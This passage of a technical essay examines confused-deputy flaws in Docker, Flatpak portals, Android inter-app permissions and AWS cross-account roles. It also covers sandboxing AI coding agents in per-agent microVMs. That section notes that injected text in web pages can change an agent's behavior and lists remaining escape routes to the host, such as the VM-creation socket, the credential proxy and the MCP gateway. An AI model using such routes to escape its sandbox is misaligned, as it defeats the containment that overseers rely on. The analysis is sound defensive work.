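A build job is much harder to filter because it legitimately needs to create containers. The proxy must read the whole request and check every directory, privilege and network setting in it. It must also use earlier requests to track which containers belong to the job and what each can do, because a request to run a command in an existing container may contain only the container's identifier and the command. If that container can write to the whole disk, so can the command. Each new Docker feature may add another setting to check, much as each new clause in Tymshare's rules for opening files created holes elsewhere.

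A filter also gives no protection if the software ignores its rules. Enhanced Container Isolation can restrict which commands a container may send through a mounted socket, but Docker Desktop 4.46.0 ignored the configuration for those restrictions. Docker announced a fix for the vulnerability, CVE-2025-10657, in September 2025.

Docker also lets administrators filter requests to the daemon with an authorization plugin. Before acting on a request, the daemon sends the plugin a description of it, and the plugin approves or refuses the request. The description can include the caller's name, the type of request and the request's body, which holds details such as the directories to share. If an administrator installs several plugins, all of them must approve.

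According to Docker's documentation, the daemon takes a caller's name from the certificate if the caller connects with one. The documentation describes no equivalent for callers on a plain Unix socket. A plugin could still forbid all callers on that socket from sharing host directories, but it would have trouble allowing one container to share them while refusing another.

Docker sends the plugin a message's body only if it is marked as text or JSON. When a caller opens an interactive session in a container, the plugin receives the opening request but none of the data that follows, so it can block the session from starting but can't block individual commands typed during it.

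These gaps are documented, so a careful administrator can allow for them. CVE-2024-41110 was an undocumented gap. A caller could craft a request that the daemon would forward to the plugin without its body. A plugin that checks the body for forbidden directories would find none and might approve the request, which the daemon would then carry out in full.

*Authz zero length regression* (2024), a record in the OSV database of open-source software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10 but describes the likelihood of exploitation as low. The flaw affected only people who used authorization plugins, and an attacker first needed access to the Docker daemon.

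The same flaw had appeared before. It was discovered in 2018 and Docker fixed it in January 2019, but developers did not carry the fix forward to version 19.03 or later ones. Docker says the omission was discovered in April 2024 and patches followed that July. Those patches were incomplete. OSV's advisory *Moby has AuthZ plugin bypass when provided oversized request bodies* (2026), published in March, describes another way to make the daemon leave out the body. (Moby is the open-source project behind Docker.) Version 29.3.1 fixed this.

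The program that checks a request and the program that carries it out must work from the same request, and the check should fail if part of it is missing. Docker similarly notes that the plugin might wrongly approve a request if it does not deny by default. Unlike the open daemon, this case is a confused deputy, because the administrator had written a policy about what callers were entitled to do and the daemon used its authority to break it.

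NVD's *CVE-2024-41110 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, recommends that people who couldn't install the patch avoid authorization plugins "and/or" restrict access to trusted parties. Removing the plugin without restricting access would make matters worse, because the daemon would return to its default of carrying out any caller's request.

### Running the daemon without root

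A third repair reduces the daemon's authority. Historically, the daemon always needed root to start, according to Tiigi, a Docker engineer quoted by Packt Hub. Docker added experimental support for running it as an ordinary user in 2019. Docker's *Rootless mode* describes how the daemon and its containers then run inside a user namespace. This kernel feature lets a process act as root towards its own containers while the rest of the system treats it as an ordinary user.

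An older option, userns-remap, also puts containers in a user namespace but leaves the daemon running as root. It limits what a program can do if it breaks out of a container, but offers less protection against requests to the daemon, because the daemon carries them out as root.

A caller that controls a rootless daemon can still do whatever the user running the daemon can do, but it can no longer take over the whole machine just by sending it requests. This is a great improvement on a shared server, because the caller can't reach other users' files. It may not help much on a developer's laptop, where the user's account typically holds the source code, cloud credentials and keys for logging in to other machines. In the earlier test, D shrinks from every file on the host to every file of the user, but S is still one project directory.

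To set up rootless mode, the administrator must install two helper programs and reserve at least 65,536 extra user IDs for each user who runs a daemon. If the old daemon is still running, the machine still has a daemon with root's rights. Limits on memory and processor time work only with a recent version of control groups together with systemd. Docker warns that rootless mode otherwise ignores those limits, so an administrator who switches to it could lose them.

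### A private daemon for each agent

AI coding agents have made the choice between these repairs more urgent. An agent working on an application may need to build images, run tests in containers and start several services at once. It also reads web pages and other people's code, which may contain text that changes the agent's behavior.

Docker's first answer was to let users mount the host's Docker socket in the agent's container, an option that its *Advanced configurations* described in January 2026 for an experimental product. The documentation warned that this gave the agent full access to a daemon with "root-level privileges", and that the agent could see and control every container on the host and might escape the sandbox. Docker recommended the option only for users who fully trusted the code that the agent worked with, which excludes many of the projects for which someone would want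 a sandbox.

The design was already changing by early February, when Rivet's *We Reverse-Engineered Docker Sandbox's Undocumented MicroVM API* (2026) described sandboxes that each ran in a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own Docker daemon. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), published in April, presents this as the main design. Docker's current documentation also describes sandboxes that run on Docker's cloud servers, but the local ones are the closest replacement for the January product.

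When an agent in a local sandbox asks for a container, the request goes to the Docker daemon in the same VM. If the agent asks to share the root directory or to have full root privileges, it gets the VM's root directory and privileges over the VM's kernel. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, which describes a trial by the university's software teams, explains that the agent cannot see or control the host's daemon or containers.

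Lampson's rule of transitivity allows a sandboxed program to call a confined copy of a service, and the private daemon is such a copy. Docker's daemon needs a lot of power to build and run containers, but it doesn't need that power over the user's own machine. The private daemon can still do this work because the VM gives it a separate kernel to control.

An older attempt at the same idea, Docker-in-Docker, runs a second daemon inside an ordinary container. Docker objects that this daemon needs elevated privileges, which weaken the container's isolation. Unlike a daemon in a VM, the second daemon also shares the host's kernel.

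A private daemon also makes it easier to clean up containers that the agent leaves behind. According to Docker's *Architecture*, containers and images remain after the agent stops, because Docker keeps the VM until someone removes it. Removing the sandbox deletes the VM and everything in it, so nobody has to search the host for leftover containers.

Docker says in its documentation that the isolation uses more resources, although it claims in its April article that "There is no tradeoff". Each sandbox needs its own VM and daemon and stores its own images, so five sandboxes that use the same image keep five copies. The April article says that sandboxes start quickly but gives no times. Docker warns elsewhere against assuming that the 125-millisecond startup time quoted for Firecracker, another microVM system, applies to its own.

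The April article also claims that there is "no path back to the host". This is true of the host's Docker daemon but not of the whole product. If the user gives a sandbox a project directory in the usual way, the agent works directly on the host's files, and deleting the sandbox doesn't undo its changes. Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the agent can read the original project but works on a private copy.

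Several services also remain outside the VM and act for the agent. One creates the VMs, and Rivet found that it has its own Unix socket and accepts requests to share a named host directory. An agent that could reach that socket would have much the same opportunity as a build job with the old Docker socket, so the isolation depends on keeping the socket out of the sandbox. Another service, a proxy on the host, carries the agent's network traffic. The agent sees only a placeholder for the user's password or key to an online service, and the proxy inserts the real one after a request leaves the VM. The agent can't copy the real password or key, but it can still make requests with the user's authority to any service for which the proxy supplies one.

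A private Docker daemon does not protect against flaws in other programs that accept requests from inside the sandbox. For example, Docker Model Runner, Docker's software for running AI models, had two flaws that let code in a container run code on the host. Docker fixed them in April 2026.

The remaining route to the host's Docker daemon is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data services. The agent sends requests to a gateway on the host, which passes them to the MCP servers the user has registered. Docker explains that local servers of the usual kind run on the host rather than in the VM, and that those packaged as container images use the host's Docker. The agent can only use the tools these servers offer, not send the daemon arbitrary requests, and the gateway can check its requests if someone has set a policy. But a server with a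 tool for starting containers would start them on the host, and deleting the agent's VM would not remove them.

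## Desktop Linux apps and the message bus

A coding agent can use a private Docker daemon because its containers don't have to run on the user's system, but desktop apps often need services that belong to the user's session. A notification has to appear on the user's screen, and the document an app edits is on the user's disk, so a private notification or file service inside the sandbox would be useless. On Linux, desktop programs reach many of these services through D-Bus, a message bus that carries requests between programs.

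### One socket for many services

A daemon runs the bus, passing messages between the programs connected to its Unix socket. Each service has a name on the bus, such as org.freedesktop.Notifications. To show a notification, an app sends a message with that name, the method to call and the method's arguments, which include the text to display. Linux desktops usually have a session bus for each logged-in user and a system bus for services that the whole machine shares.

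Systemd, which starts background services, accepts requests over D-Bus. The documentation of Bubblewrap, a tool for building sandboxes, warns that a D-Bus socket placed in the sandbox "can be used to execute commands via systemd". Systemd creates the process that runs the command, so the process does not inherit the app's restrictions.

Bubblewrap starts with an empty file system and adds only what its caller lists. According to its documentation, the protection depends entirely on those choices, and anything added to the sandbox could help a program gain privileges. Sharing a whole directory is therefore risky. The blogger sloonz describes a sandboxed terminal program that needs the display server's socket to open a window. The directory containing that socket also holds the sockets of the session bus and the SSH agent, a program that uses the user's login keys on request.

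Some tools still expose the whole bus to containers. In podbox, a small container tool, turning on D-Bus integration gives the container unfiltered access to the host's session bus unless the user adds filtering rules, according to podbox's *D-Bus Proxy*.

A sandbox that filters system calls can easily miss requests made over D-Bus, because ordinary programs send bytes to sockets all the time. Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), a paper on such sandboxes, lists overlooking indirect paths to resources among the mistakes their builders can make. A program can reach many services through a single D-Bus socket, and installing another program can add a new one.

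### Filtering messages by service

Flatpak, a system for distributing and running sandboxed desktop apps, builds its sandboxes with Bubblewrap. It normally keeps the real bus socket out of the sandbox and gives the app access to the bus through a proxy:

1. Flatpak starts the proxy outside the sandbox and puts the proxy's socket where the app expects the bus.
2. The app connects to this socket, and the proxy opens its own connection to the real bus.
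3. The proxy compares each message with the app's rules and forwards the ones they allow.

According to Arch Linux's manual page for *xdg-dbus-proxy*, which describes the second step, the proxy can also run without filtering. Flatpak has separate settings for letting an app "talk to" a name and "own" one. An app that owns a name receives the requests that other programs send to that name. Owning the wrong name could be dangerous too, since an app that took over a password service's name might receive other programs' passwords.

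Let P be what the app may do directly, and let D(n) be what the service named n will do for it. If the app may talk to the services n₁ to nₖ, its authority is

P ∪ D(n₁) ∪ D(n₂) ∪ … ∪ D(nₖ)

The number of bus names an app may talk to is a poor measure of what it can do through them. According to a reply in the GNOME forum thread *Expose host environment variables?*, a Flatpak app that may talk to org.freedesktop.Flatpak can run any command on the host. That one name gives the app nearly all of the user's authority. Another service, org.freedesktop.portal.Flatpak, is supposed to start only sandboxed processes. Anyone reviewing an app's permissions has to notice the word "portal" and know what it means.

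The proxy also has finer rules that can limit an app to certain methods of a service, but they don't restrict the arguments. For example, a rule can let an app ask a service to delete a file without controlling which file.

### Portals and the file chooser

Flatpak relies on portals, which are services designed to accept requests from untrusted apps. A portal runs outside the sandbox with the user's rights, so it has to decide which requests to carry out, and many portals do this by asking the user.

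The file chooser shows how this can work. Suppose a sandboxed text editor has no access to the user's documents, and the user wants to open a letter:

1. The editor asks the file chooser portal for a file. It can suggest a title for the dialog and a folder to start in.
2. The portal opens a dialog outside the sandbox. The user can browse their files there, but the editor can't see the list.
3. The user selects the letter.
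4. The portal makes that one file available in the sandbox and tells the editor where to find it.

The user's choice in the dialog both names the file and grants the editor access to it, much like handing the editor a capability. Unlike Hardy's compiler, the dialog has no rights beyond the user's, so the user can't select a file they couldn't open themselves.

The earlier test for a safe daemon, D ⊆ S, also works for opening files. Before the user chooses a letter, it is in neither D, the files the portal will open for the editor, nor S, the files the sandbox is meant to allow. The choice adds the letter to both sets, so the test still holds even though the editor can now open it. An administrator couldn't have written a rule allowing that letter in advance without knowing which one the user would want.

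The method works less well when a program needs files that the user didn't select. A video player may need the subtitle file next to a film, but selecting the film doesn't grant access to the subtitles. A compiler has the same problem when source code refers to other files by name. A developer may respond by requesting access to whole folders in the app's permissions, and the portal then adds no protection for the files in them. The user can also make a poor choice, for example if the app gives the dialog a misleading title.

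A portal must also identify the app that sent a request. Flatpak puts an identifying file in each sandbox for portals and other services to check. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-41133* (2021) describes a flaw that let some apps replace this file or make it disappear, using recent system calls that Flatpak didn't block. Services on the host could then treat the app as an ordinary program and skip the rules for sandboxed ones. The flaw affected apps that could connect directly to certain Unix sockets, such as those for the display or sound. Flatpak 1.12.0 fixed it.

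### Settings that reached the wrong process

The Flatpak portal, org.freedesktop.portal.Flatpak, starts processes. Browsers such as Chromium handle untrusted web pages in separate processes with tighter restrictions than the browser's own. A browser in a Flatpak sandbox asks the portal to start these processes in new sandboxes. According to OSV's *CVE-2021-21261* (2021), the new sandbox may have the same security settings as the caller's or more restrictive ones. If P(x) is again what x may do itself, the portal should ensure that

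P(new process) ⊆ P(app)

The portal has to enforce this itself, because the new process is not a child of the app.

An app's request can include environment variables, which are named settings that a process receives when it starts. Apps have good reasons to use them. According to a bug report about WebKit, a browser engine, clearing them broke part of a browser. In *flatpak-spawn subsandbox clears environment variables*, Larsson (2021) suggested an option to forward all the variables of the program making the request.

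To create the new sandbox, the portal ran the command "flatpak run", which had to run unsandboxed because it set up the sandbox. The portal started the command with the app's environment variables so that they would reach the new process. But the variables also affected the command itself, and some variables can make a program load extra code. A malicious app could therefore run code outside the sandbox before the new sandbox existed.

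The app was allowed to choose settings for a restricted process, but the portal also applied them to an unrestricted one. The portal was a confused deputy rather than an open service like the default Docker daemon, because it let a caller cause something that its own rules forbade.

Simon McVittie, a Flatpak developer, discovered the flaw. It had been present since version 0.11.4, and versions 1.8.5 and 1.10.0 fixed it, according to McVittie (2021), in *CVE-2021-21261*. His commit messages in *flatpak 1.6.2 fix CVE 2021 21261.patch* (2021) explain the repair, which keeps the app's variables separate from those of the programs that build the sandbox:

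- The portal no longer puts the app's variables in the environment of "flatpak run". It passes them as data through an open file.
- "Flatpak run" turns them into instructions for Bubblewrap to set the variables for the sandboxed process.
- Bubblewrap itself starts with an empty environment.

McVittie notes that the fix also needs the change to Bubblewrap's environment, because Bubblewrap starts outside the new sandbox too and an app could otherwise have attacked it the same way. Passing the variables through an open file also keeps any passwords or tokens out of the command's text, which other users of the machine can often read.

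The first fixed versions broke Flatpak's build command on some systems, and version 1.10.1 repaired that. Users who couldn't update could turn off the portal, but according to OSV, this would stop many apps from working correctly. Turning it off is therefore much less practical than withholding the Docker socket from a container that doesn't need it.

### Paths that lead outside the sandbox

In April 2026, Flatpak fixed another critical flaw in the same portal. *4 security fixes in Flatpak, including critical CVE-2026-34078* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the project's advisories. An app can ask the portal to share certain files with a new sandbox, and the portal accepted paths that the app controlled. Such a path could be a symbolic link, which redirects any program that opens it to another path.

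"Flatpak run" followed the link outside the sandbox, where it could reach files that the app could not. It then added whatever it found to the new sandbox. Every Flatpak app could use this to read and write files on the host and eventually run code there. As in 2021, a value that was supposed to affect only a restricted process also affected an unrestricted one, but in 2026 it changed which files the unrestricted program selected rather than how the program ran.

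The same release fixed a flaw in how Flatpak removes old cache files. Flatpak didn't properly check that a path controlled by the app was inside the cache directory, so an app could make it delete other files on the host. A less serious flaw let one user ask the service that manages apps installed for the whole system to cancel another user's download. The service then stopped tracking the download without cancelling it, which made the download impossible to stop.

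Part of the fix for CVE-2026-34078 was to use file descriptors for the directories that hold an app and its supporting files, according to a commit message in the package from AlmaLinux (2026). A descriptor keeps referring to the same directory even if someone changes a link along the path to it. The change broke a case in which an app starts a sandbox without its usual files, and the developers had to restore it. Flatpak 1.16.4 and 1.17.4 contained the security fixes, and 1.16.5 and 1.17.5 repaired problems that the critical fix had caused. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34078* (2026) still listed the Flatpak packages in Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 as vulnerable on 30 June.

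A service that checks a path before using it can still act on the wrong file if the app changes the path in between. *xdg-desktop-portal GHSA-rqr9-jwwf-wxgj* (McVittie, 2026) describes this problem in the Trash portal, which moves files to the trash for sandboxed apps. An app could ask the portal to trash a file that the app owned, then replace the file with a link after the portal's check. The portal would trash the link's target, even if the app had no access to it. Version 1.20.4 fixed the flaw.

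Salaün (2026) warns in *Landlock* that ordinary programs can run into race conditions like this when they enforce restrictions on resources the kernel manages. He cites Garfinkel's paper for the related danger that such a program's information about the system may differ from the kernel's. The Trash portal had approved one file, but by the time it acted, the kernel found a different file at the same path.

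According to its documentation, Bubblewrap avoids such races by always accessing files as the user who started it. This protects other users and the administrator, because the kernel still applies that user's limits. The same approach doesn't solve the problem for a portal, because the portal and the sandboxed app normally run as the same user. The kernel lets the portal trash any file the user could trash, including files the sandbox was supposed to protect.

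More flaws of this type followed. Flatpak 1.18.1 fixed ten vulnerabilities in August, and *Flatpak 1.18.1 fixes multiple vulnerabilities* (McVittie, 2026) describes eight of them as involving links or paths that lead outside the intended directory. One gave an app full read and write access to the host's files through links in its data directory. Not all ten involve a sandboxed app. Some concern building or installing apps, and another let ordinary users install older versions of system apps.

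### What the kernel can restrict

Landlock's recent control over sockets with a path can stop an app from connecting to them. Wang (2025), in *Implement scope control for pathname Unix sockets*, had earlier proposed blocking connections to all such sockets outside the sandbox, with no way at that stage to make exceptions. Under this rule, a desktop app would lose access to both the display server and the SSH agent.

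Günther Noack wrote a more flexible version, which Iwashima (2026) reviewed under the title *Control pathname UNIX domain socket resolution by path*. It lets a sandbox block outside sockets in general and allow particular ones by path. Salaün (2026) submitted the change for Linux 7.1 in April, in *Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, and the kernel's main documentation now includes it. Some coding agents have similar lists of allowed sockets.

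The kernel checks the rule when a process connects to a socket or sends a message to a socket's address. It doesn't check again for each message on an existing connection. A program that starts a sandbox must therefore not pass in connections it has already opened to outside services.

Updating the kernel doesn't apply the new rule to existing sandboxes. Each sandbox has to list the kinds of access Landlock should control, so that an update can't unexpectedly break an app. Salaün recommends that programs on an older kernel leave out any restriction the kernel doesn't support and enforce the rest. This keeps the app working with as much protection as the kernel offers, but the same app may be able to reach the SSH agent on one computer and not on another.

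A Landlock rule could block the real D-Bus socket and allow only the socket of Flatpak's proxy. The app would then have to go through the proxy's filter even if someone accidentally left the real socket visible in the sandbox. But the rule can't restrict what the app requests after it connects. Suppose a photo editor sends the Trash portal one request to remove a temporary image and another that would remove the user's tax records. Landlock can't distinguish the requests because both use the same socket, and the proxy can't because both call the same method on the same service. Only the portal can tell the two files apart, and it has to make sure that the file it checks is the one it removes.

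## Android apps that borrow another app's permissions

Android gives each app its own user ID, which the kernel can use to tell apps apart. It can't do this with a Flatpak portal and the apps it serves, because they normally run as the same user. An Android app runs in its own process, keeps its data in storage that other apps can't read, and can do little else by default. To use the camera or send a text message, it needs a permission that the user has granted to that app. But an app without permission to send text messages may still be able to send one through another app that has the permission and accepts requests.

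### How one app acts for another

On Android, a permission is a named right such as CAMERA or READ_CONTACTS, and each app lists the ones it wants in a file called the manifest. Android automatically grants "normal" permissions, such as permission to change the wallpaper. "Dangerous" ones, such as permission to record sound, need the user's approval. Android grants "signature" permissions only to apps signed with the same developer key as the app that defined them.

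Early versions of Android asked the user to approve all of an app's permissions during installation. Since Android 6.0, apps have had to ask for a dangerous permission when they need it, according to *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026). Related permissions are an exception. If the user has let an app read text messages, an update can add the right to send them without a new prompt. Among apps with more than one version in the paper's collection, 17 per cent had gained a permission this way.

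Apps consist of components, such as services that work in the background and receivers that react to announcements. A developer can make a component public, and other apps can then send it an intent, a message describing what they want done. This lets developers avoid duplicating work. For example, Beer Cloud, an app for finding bars that serve a particular beer, used another app, ZXing, to scan the barcode on a bottle, so it didn't need its own scanner or permission to use the camera.

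*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) examines the problem of permission re-delegation, which occurs when an app with a user-controlled permission performs a privileged task for an app without that permission, and the user isn't involved. Suppose a messaging app has a public function that sends a text message. A game without the text permission calls the function, and the messaging app asks Android to send the text. Android checks the messaging app's permission and sends the text.

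Felt and colleagues treat this borrowing of permissions as a special case of Hardy's confused deputy. The developer of the app that holds the permission may expose a function by accident, fail to foresee how another app will use it, or write a faulty rule about who may use it. The researchers exclude cases where an app shares data it had already obtained for its own purposes, such as a stored location.

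### Looking for flaws in 872 apps

To estimate how many apps could have this problem, Felt and colleagues collected 872 apps: the 756 most popular free apps and 100 most popular paid apps in Android's store, plus the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2. They counted an app as at risk if it requested notable permissions and had a public service or receiver that its manifest didn't protect. By this measure, 320 apps, or 37 per cent, were at risk, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

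An app at risk does not necessarily have a flaw, because its public component may do nothing privileged or may check its callers in code. But when Felt and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen apps with public components, they found only one that used such a check to protect a service or receiver.

They then looked for actual flaws in the system apps. A tool disassembled each app, mapped the calls between its functions, and searched for paths from a public component to a function that needs a permission. They built test attacks for the paths it found, using only functions whose effects they could observe. They confirmed 15 flaws in five apps, and all the attacks worked in the background without any visible sign.

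The Settings app, for example, had a receiver that turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off. It was meant for intents from the app's own buttons but accepted them from any app. The Desk Clock app would play an alarm at any app's request, and if the request gave no end time, the phone kept ringing and vibrating until the user stopped the Desk Clock process. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws. The tool may have missed others because it couldn't follow some common programming structures and the documentation of Android's permissions was incomplete.

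### The intersection rule

Felt and colleagues wanted a fix that didn't depend on app developers, who have little reason to prevent a problem that doesn't harm their own app. They objected to relying on capabilities for the same reason. A carelessly written deputy could still use its own capability instead of the one its requester supplied.

Their repair, IPC inspection, puts the decision in the operating system. (IPC stands for inter-process communication.) It works as follows:

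1. An app starts with the permissions that the user has granted it.
2. When another app sends it a request, Android removes every permission that the requester lacks. The requester's own permissions don't change.
3. When the receiving app tries to do something privileged, Android checks the reduced set and refuses if the permission is missing.

If P(R) is the requester's current set of permissions and P(D) the deputy's, then after the request

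P(D) becomes P(D) ∩ P(R)

The rule also applies when the deputy passes the work to a third app. That app keeps only the permissions that all three apps have, so a requester gains no permissions by going through an intermediary.

In the five-file example, the caller may write files 1 and 2, and the daemon may write all five. Once the caller sends a request, the daemon may write only

{1, 2, 3, 4, 5} ∩ {1, 2} = {1, 2}

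Its programmer set it to write files 2, 3 and 4 for others, so it will write just file 2. More generally, if the daemon is willing to write the files in W, a caller with permission P has the authority

P ∪ (W ∩ P) = P

The caller's authority no longer exceeds its permission. A child process that isn't allowed to write files can't change any through the daemon, whereas before it could have changed three. Gallo's 2026 rule for actions with several causes uses the same intersection, but it requires a record of what caused each action. IPC inspection works without one because it treats everything an app does after receiving a request as if the requester had influenced it.

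Felt and colleagues built the mechanism into Android 2.2, and it stopped all the attacks they had found. It doesn't stop an app from passing on data it obtained earlier for its own use.

### What the rule costs

Many deputies are useful because they can do things their callers can't. Under IPC inspection, ZXing would lose camera access whenever Beer Cloud asked it to scan a barcode. For scanning to work, Beer Cloud's developer would have to request the camera permission, which would also let the app take pictures directly. A rule meant to stop apps from using permissions they don't have would therefore lead some of them to request more. ZXing already asked the user before performing privileged tasks, so the rule added no security in its case.

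Asking the user whether to allow a particular delegation would avoid this. Felt and colleagues proposed a prompt that names both apps, after which Android would restore the deputy's permission, but they didn't build it. A later system, EnTrust, traces how a request to use a sensor such as a camera or microphone passes from program to program, and asks the user to approve that path. According to *Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs* (2018), EnTrust improved participants' ability to avoid attacks by 54 to 64 per cent in a laboratory study. In a separate field study, users had to make at most four such decisions per program.

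Programs that serve several apps have a different problem. If the daemon in the example next receives a request from an app that may write only files 3 and 4, its permissions become

{1, 2} ∩ {3, 4} = ∅

It can no longer write anything, even for itself, until it restarts. A malicious app could cause this on purpose by sending a harmless request.

IPC inspection avoids most such cases by starting a new copy, or instance, of the deputy to handle a request that would reduce its permissions. The user keeps using the main instance, which retains its full permissions. Extra instances use memory and battery, though Felt and colleagues expected that usually only one would be open at once. All instances of an app can read the same files, so one could save a request that another later carries out with full permissions. The researchers expected this to be rare in honest apps, but a mail program that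 queues outgoing messages might do it routinely.

Some apps can't run as several instances. For example, Android's Music app tracked the current song and playlist in one long-running service. The proposed solution was to let such an app reject any requester that lacked any of the permissions the app itself needed. Under this rule, ScrobbleDroid, which published the songs its user had played, would have needed four more permissions to keep using Music, although the playback service didn't use all four.

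The rule doesn't apply to replies. If it did, Beer Cloud would lose its location permission when it received a barcode from ZXing, which had no such permission, and couldn't search for nearby bars. Because of this exemption, an app can mislead a more privileged one by sending a false reply.

Of 20 randomly chosen apps, 11 deliberately offered functions to other apps, used other apps' functions or did both. The rule might have required their developers to make changes. Four of the 20, including one that also offered functions deliberately, exposed functions by accident. The rule would have kept malicious apps from misusing those functions and would not have disturbed normal use.

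### Stack inspection in Java

Java programs can mix trusted and untrusted code in one process, so they can have confused deputies without any messages between apps. Java protects against this with stack inspection. When code attempts something privileged, the system checks the call stack, which lists the functions that are waiting for another function to finish, and blocks the attempt if any function on it lacks the necessary right. An untrusted function therefore can't open a protected file by calling a trusted one.

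However, Java made an exception for privileged code that reasserted its rights, and the system then ignored the functions that had called it. A program like Unix's password changer would need this exception, because it has to change a file that its callers aren't allowed to change. But the developer must check the request before reasserting the rights, and a mistake there brings back the confused deputy.

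History-based access control, a related method, reduces a program's rights after it interacts with untrusted code but lets the program ask for them back once it has checked what it received. Felt and colleagues considered this option but left it out of IPC inspection because a developer could restore the rights every time Android refused an action. This makes IPC inspection harder to misuse, but a deputy's rights stay reduced even when it has checked a request properly.

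Stack inspection is also hard to apply to Android. Apps run in separate processes with separate stacks, so the requester doesn't appear on the deputy's stack unless the system adds it. Even then, an app often sends messages between its own components to complete one task, and each message starts a new stack.

### The checks Android leaves to developers

Android lets each deputy control which callers it accepts. A developer can specify in the manifest that callers of a component must hold a certain permission. The component can also check the caller's identity or permissions at runtime. A developer who understands the request can therefore allow cases that the intersection rule would forbid, such as a scan that the user has just approved.

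These checks are easy to get wrong. According to *Intent redirection*, a page in the official Android Developers documentation, the function checkCallingPermission() returns a number rather than raising an error when the caller lacks a permission. The request continues unless the developer's code acts on that number. The function also doesn't work in every context. Another function, getCallingActivity(), is meant to identify the caller, but a malicious app can make it return nothing.

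Checking the immediate caller also isn't enough when an app forwards requests. Some apps accept an intent that contains a second intent, then send the second one as their own. A malicious app can use this to reach a private component of the forwarding app, because Android treats the request as coming from the forwarding app itself. Android 16 protects against this by default. According to Android Developers, developers can turn the protection off for an intent if it interferes with a legitimate use, so it again depends on their judgement.

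Since Android 12, apps have also been able to report the whole chain of apps behind a request for protected data. If app A asks app B for contacts and B asks app C, B can include A in its request, according to Android Developers' *AttributionSource*. The source of the data then checks that every app in the chain has permission before releasing the data. This is close to the intersection rule, but it applies to a single request, so B doesn't lose permissions it needs for other callers. But if B's developer forgets to include A, the request looks like B's own.

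### How common the flaws remain

The 2011 flaws are long out of date, but researchers found many more like them in later phones. In *FirmScope*, Elsabagh, Johnson and colleagues (2020) analysed 2,017 firmware images, the packages of system software that come with phones and other devices, from more than 100 vendors and covering Android 4.0 to 9.0. An automated tool found 850 different privilege-escalation flaws in the pre-installed apps, and 77 per cent of the images had at least one. Some let an ordinary app record the screen, send text messages or erase the user's data.

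In one case, a system app accepted a command from any other app, stored it and ran it with the system's rights when the user plugged in the charger. Stack inspection would miss this, because the requester is no longer on the stack by then. IPC inspection might not help either, since it removes permissions, but the command's rights come from the system's user account.

Users typically can't uninstall such apps, so they have to wait for the vendor to update them. The 77 per cent is a share of software images, not of phones in use, and it covers a somewhat wider class of flaws than permission re-delegation. By the time of publication, vendors had received reports of 370 of the flaws, and 147 had entries in the public CVE list. *DEFInit*, a study of vendors' start-up routines, confirmed 89 cases in which an ordinary app could trigger a sensitive action through a pre-installed one.

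The most recent evidence concerns data, which Felt and colleagues had largely set aside. Developers can define their own permissions to protect a component. If they don't choose a protection level, Android uses "normal" and grants the permission to any app that requests it. Akanji and colleagues searched nearly six million apps for databases protected only by such permissions. They found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app exposed sensitive data and the other contained code to access it.

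To test whether this worked on Android 16, they built small apps with no dangerous permissions and ran them against 39 of the exposed databases. All the attempts succeeded. Twelve returned contact data, eight returned login credentials, and one returned medical records. Android's access log recorded that the app that owned the database had originally read the protected data, so the log alone wouldn't reveal who eventually received it.

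A few hundred pairs is a small number among millions of apps, but Akanji and colleagues consider it a minimum because their method misses some kinds of access. Of the 102 apps still in Google's store, 24 had at least 100 million installations each. App developers may not know that their apps read another company's data. In 46 per cent of the pairs where Akanji and colleagues could trace the code responsible, it came entirely from outside software libraries.

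None of these studies repeats the 2011 survey on current apps, so its figure of 37 per cent has no up-to-date equivalent. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), a review of the research, finds few analyses of modern apps. It also notes that researchers often examine one app at a time, which can miss leaks that involve several apps.

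## Services that act for many customers

Android can identify the app that sent a request to another app, because both run on the same phone. When one company's computer sends a request to another's over the internet, they share no operating system that could identify the sender, so the receiving service has to rely on credentials, such as a password, key or token. Credentials can show which company is calling, but often not which of its customers asked for the call. A company that acts for thousands of customers may use the same credentials for all of them.

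### A monitoring company with many customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Each customer has an account containing its servers, files and settings, which other accounts can't reach by default. Many customers hire outside companies to look after part of their account. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes Example Corp, a fictional company that monitors its customers' spending and has to read data in all their accounts.

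Suppose a bakery hires Example Corp. The bakery creates a role, which is a set of permissions in its account that someone else can take on temporarily. AWS explains that a role has two policies:

- The trust policy specifies who may assume the role. Here it lists Example Corp's AWS account.
- The permission policy specifies what the role allows, such as reading the bakery's data without changing anything.

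The role also has an identifier, called an Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which the bakery gives to Example Corp. When Example Corp needs the data, it sends the ARN to AWS. AWS checks the trust policy and returns temporary credentials with the role's permissions, so the bakery doesn't have to share a password or key.

A second customer signs up with Example Corp and supplies the bakery's ARN instead of its own. ARNs aren't secret, so the customer may have seen or guessed this one. Example Corp requests the role, and AWS grants it because the trust policy allows Example Corp to assume it. Example Corp then shows the bakery's data to the second customer.

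Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't keep them apart, while Example Corp has a separate source for every customer. If R(c) is the set of roles that customer c has created for Example Corp, AWS will let the company assume any role in

R(bakery) ∪ R(second customer) ∪ …

A request from the second customer should lead only to a role in R(second customer), but AWS can't check this because it has no information about which customer Example Corp is working for.

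### Why the company must assign the external ID

The usual fix is an external ID, a customer identifier that Example Corp includes when it requests a role. Suppose Example Corp assigns 12345 to the bakery and 67890 to the second customer. The bakery adds a condition requiring 12345 to its trust policy. If the second customer supplies the bakery's ARN, Example Corp sends that ARN with 67890, and AWS refuses the request. The external ID works somewhat like Tymshare's "switch hats" call, which let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but it can distinguish any number of customers.

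Let c be the customer who made the request and r the role that the customer named. Let x(c) be the ID that Example Corp has on file for c, and e(r) the ID that the role's trust policy requires. AWS now lets Example Corp assume the role only if

x(c) = e(r)

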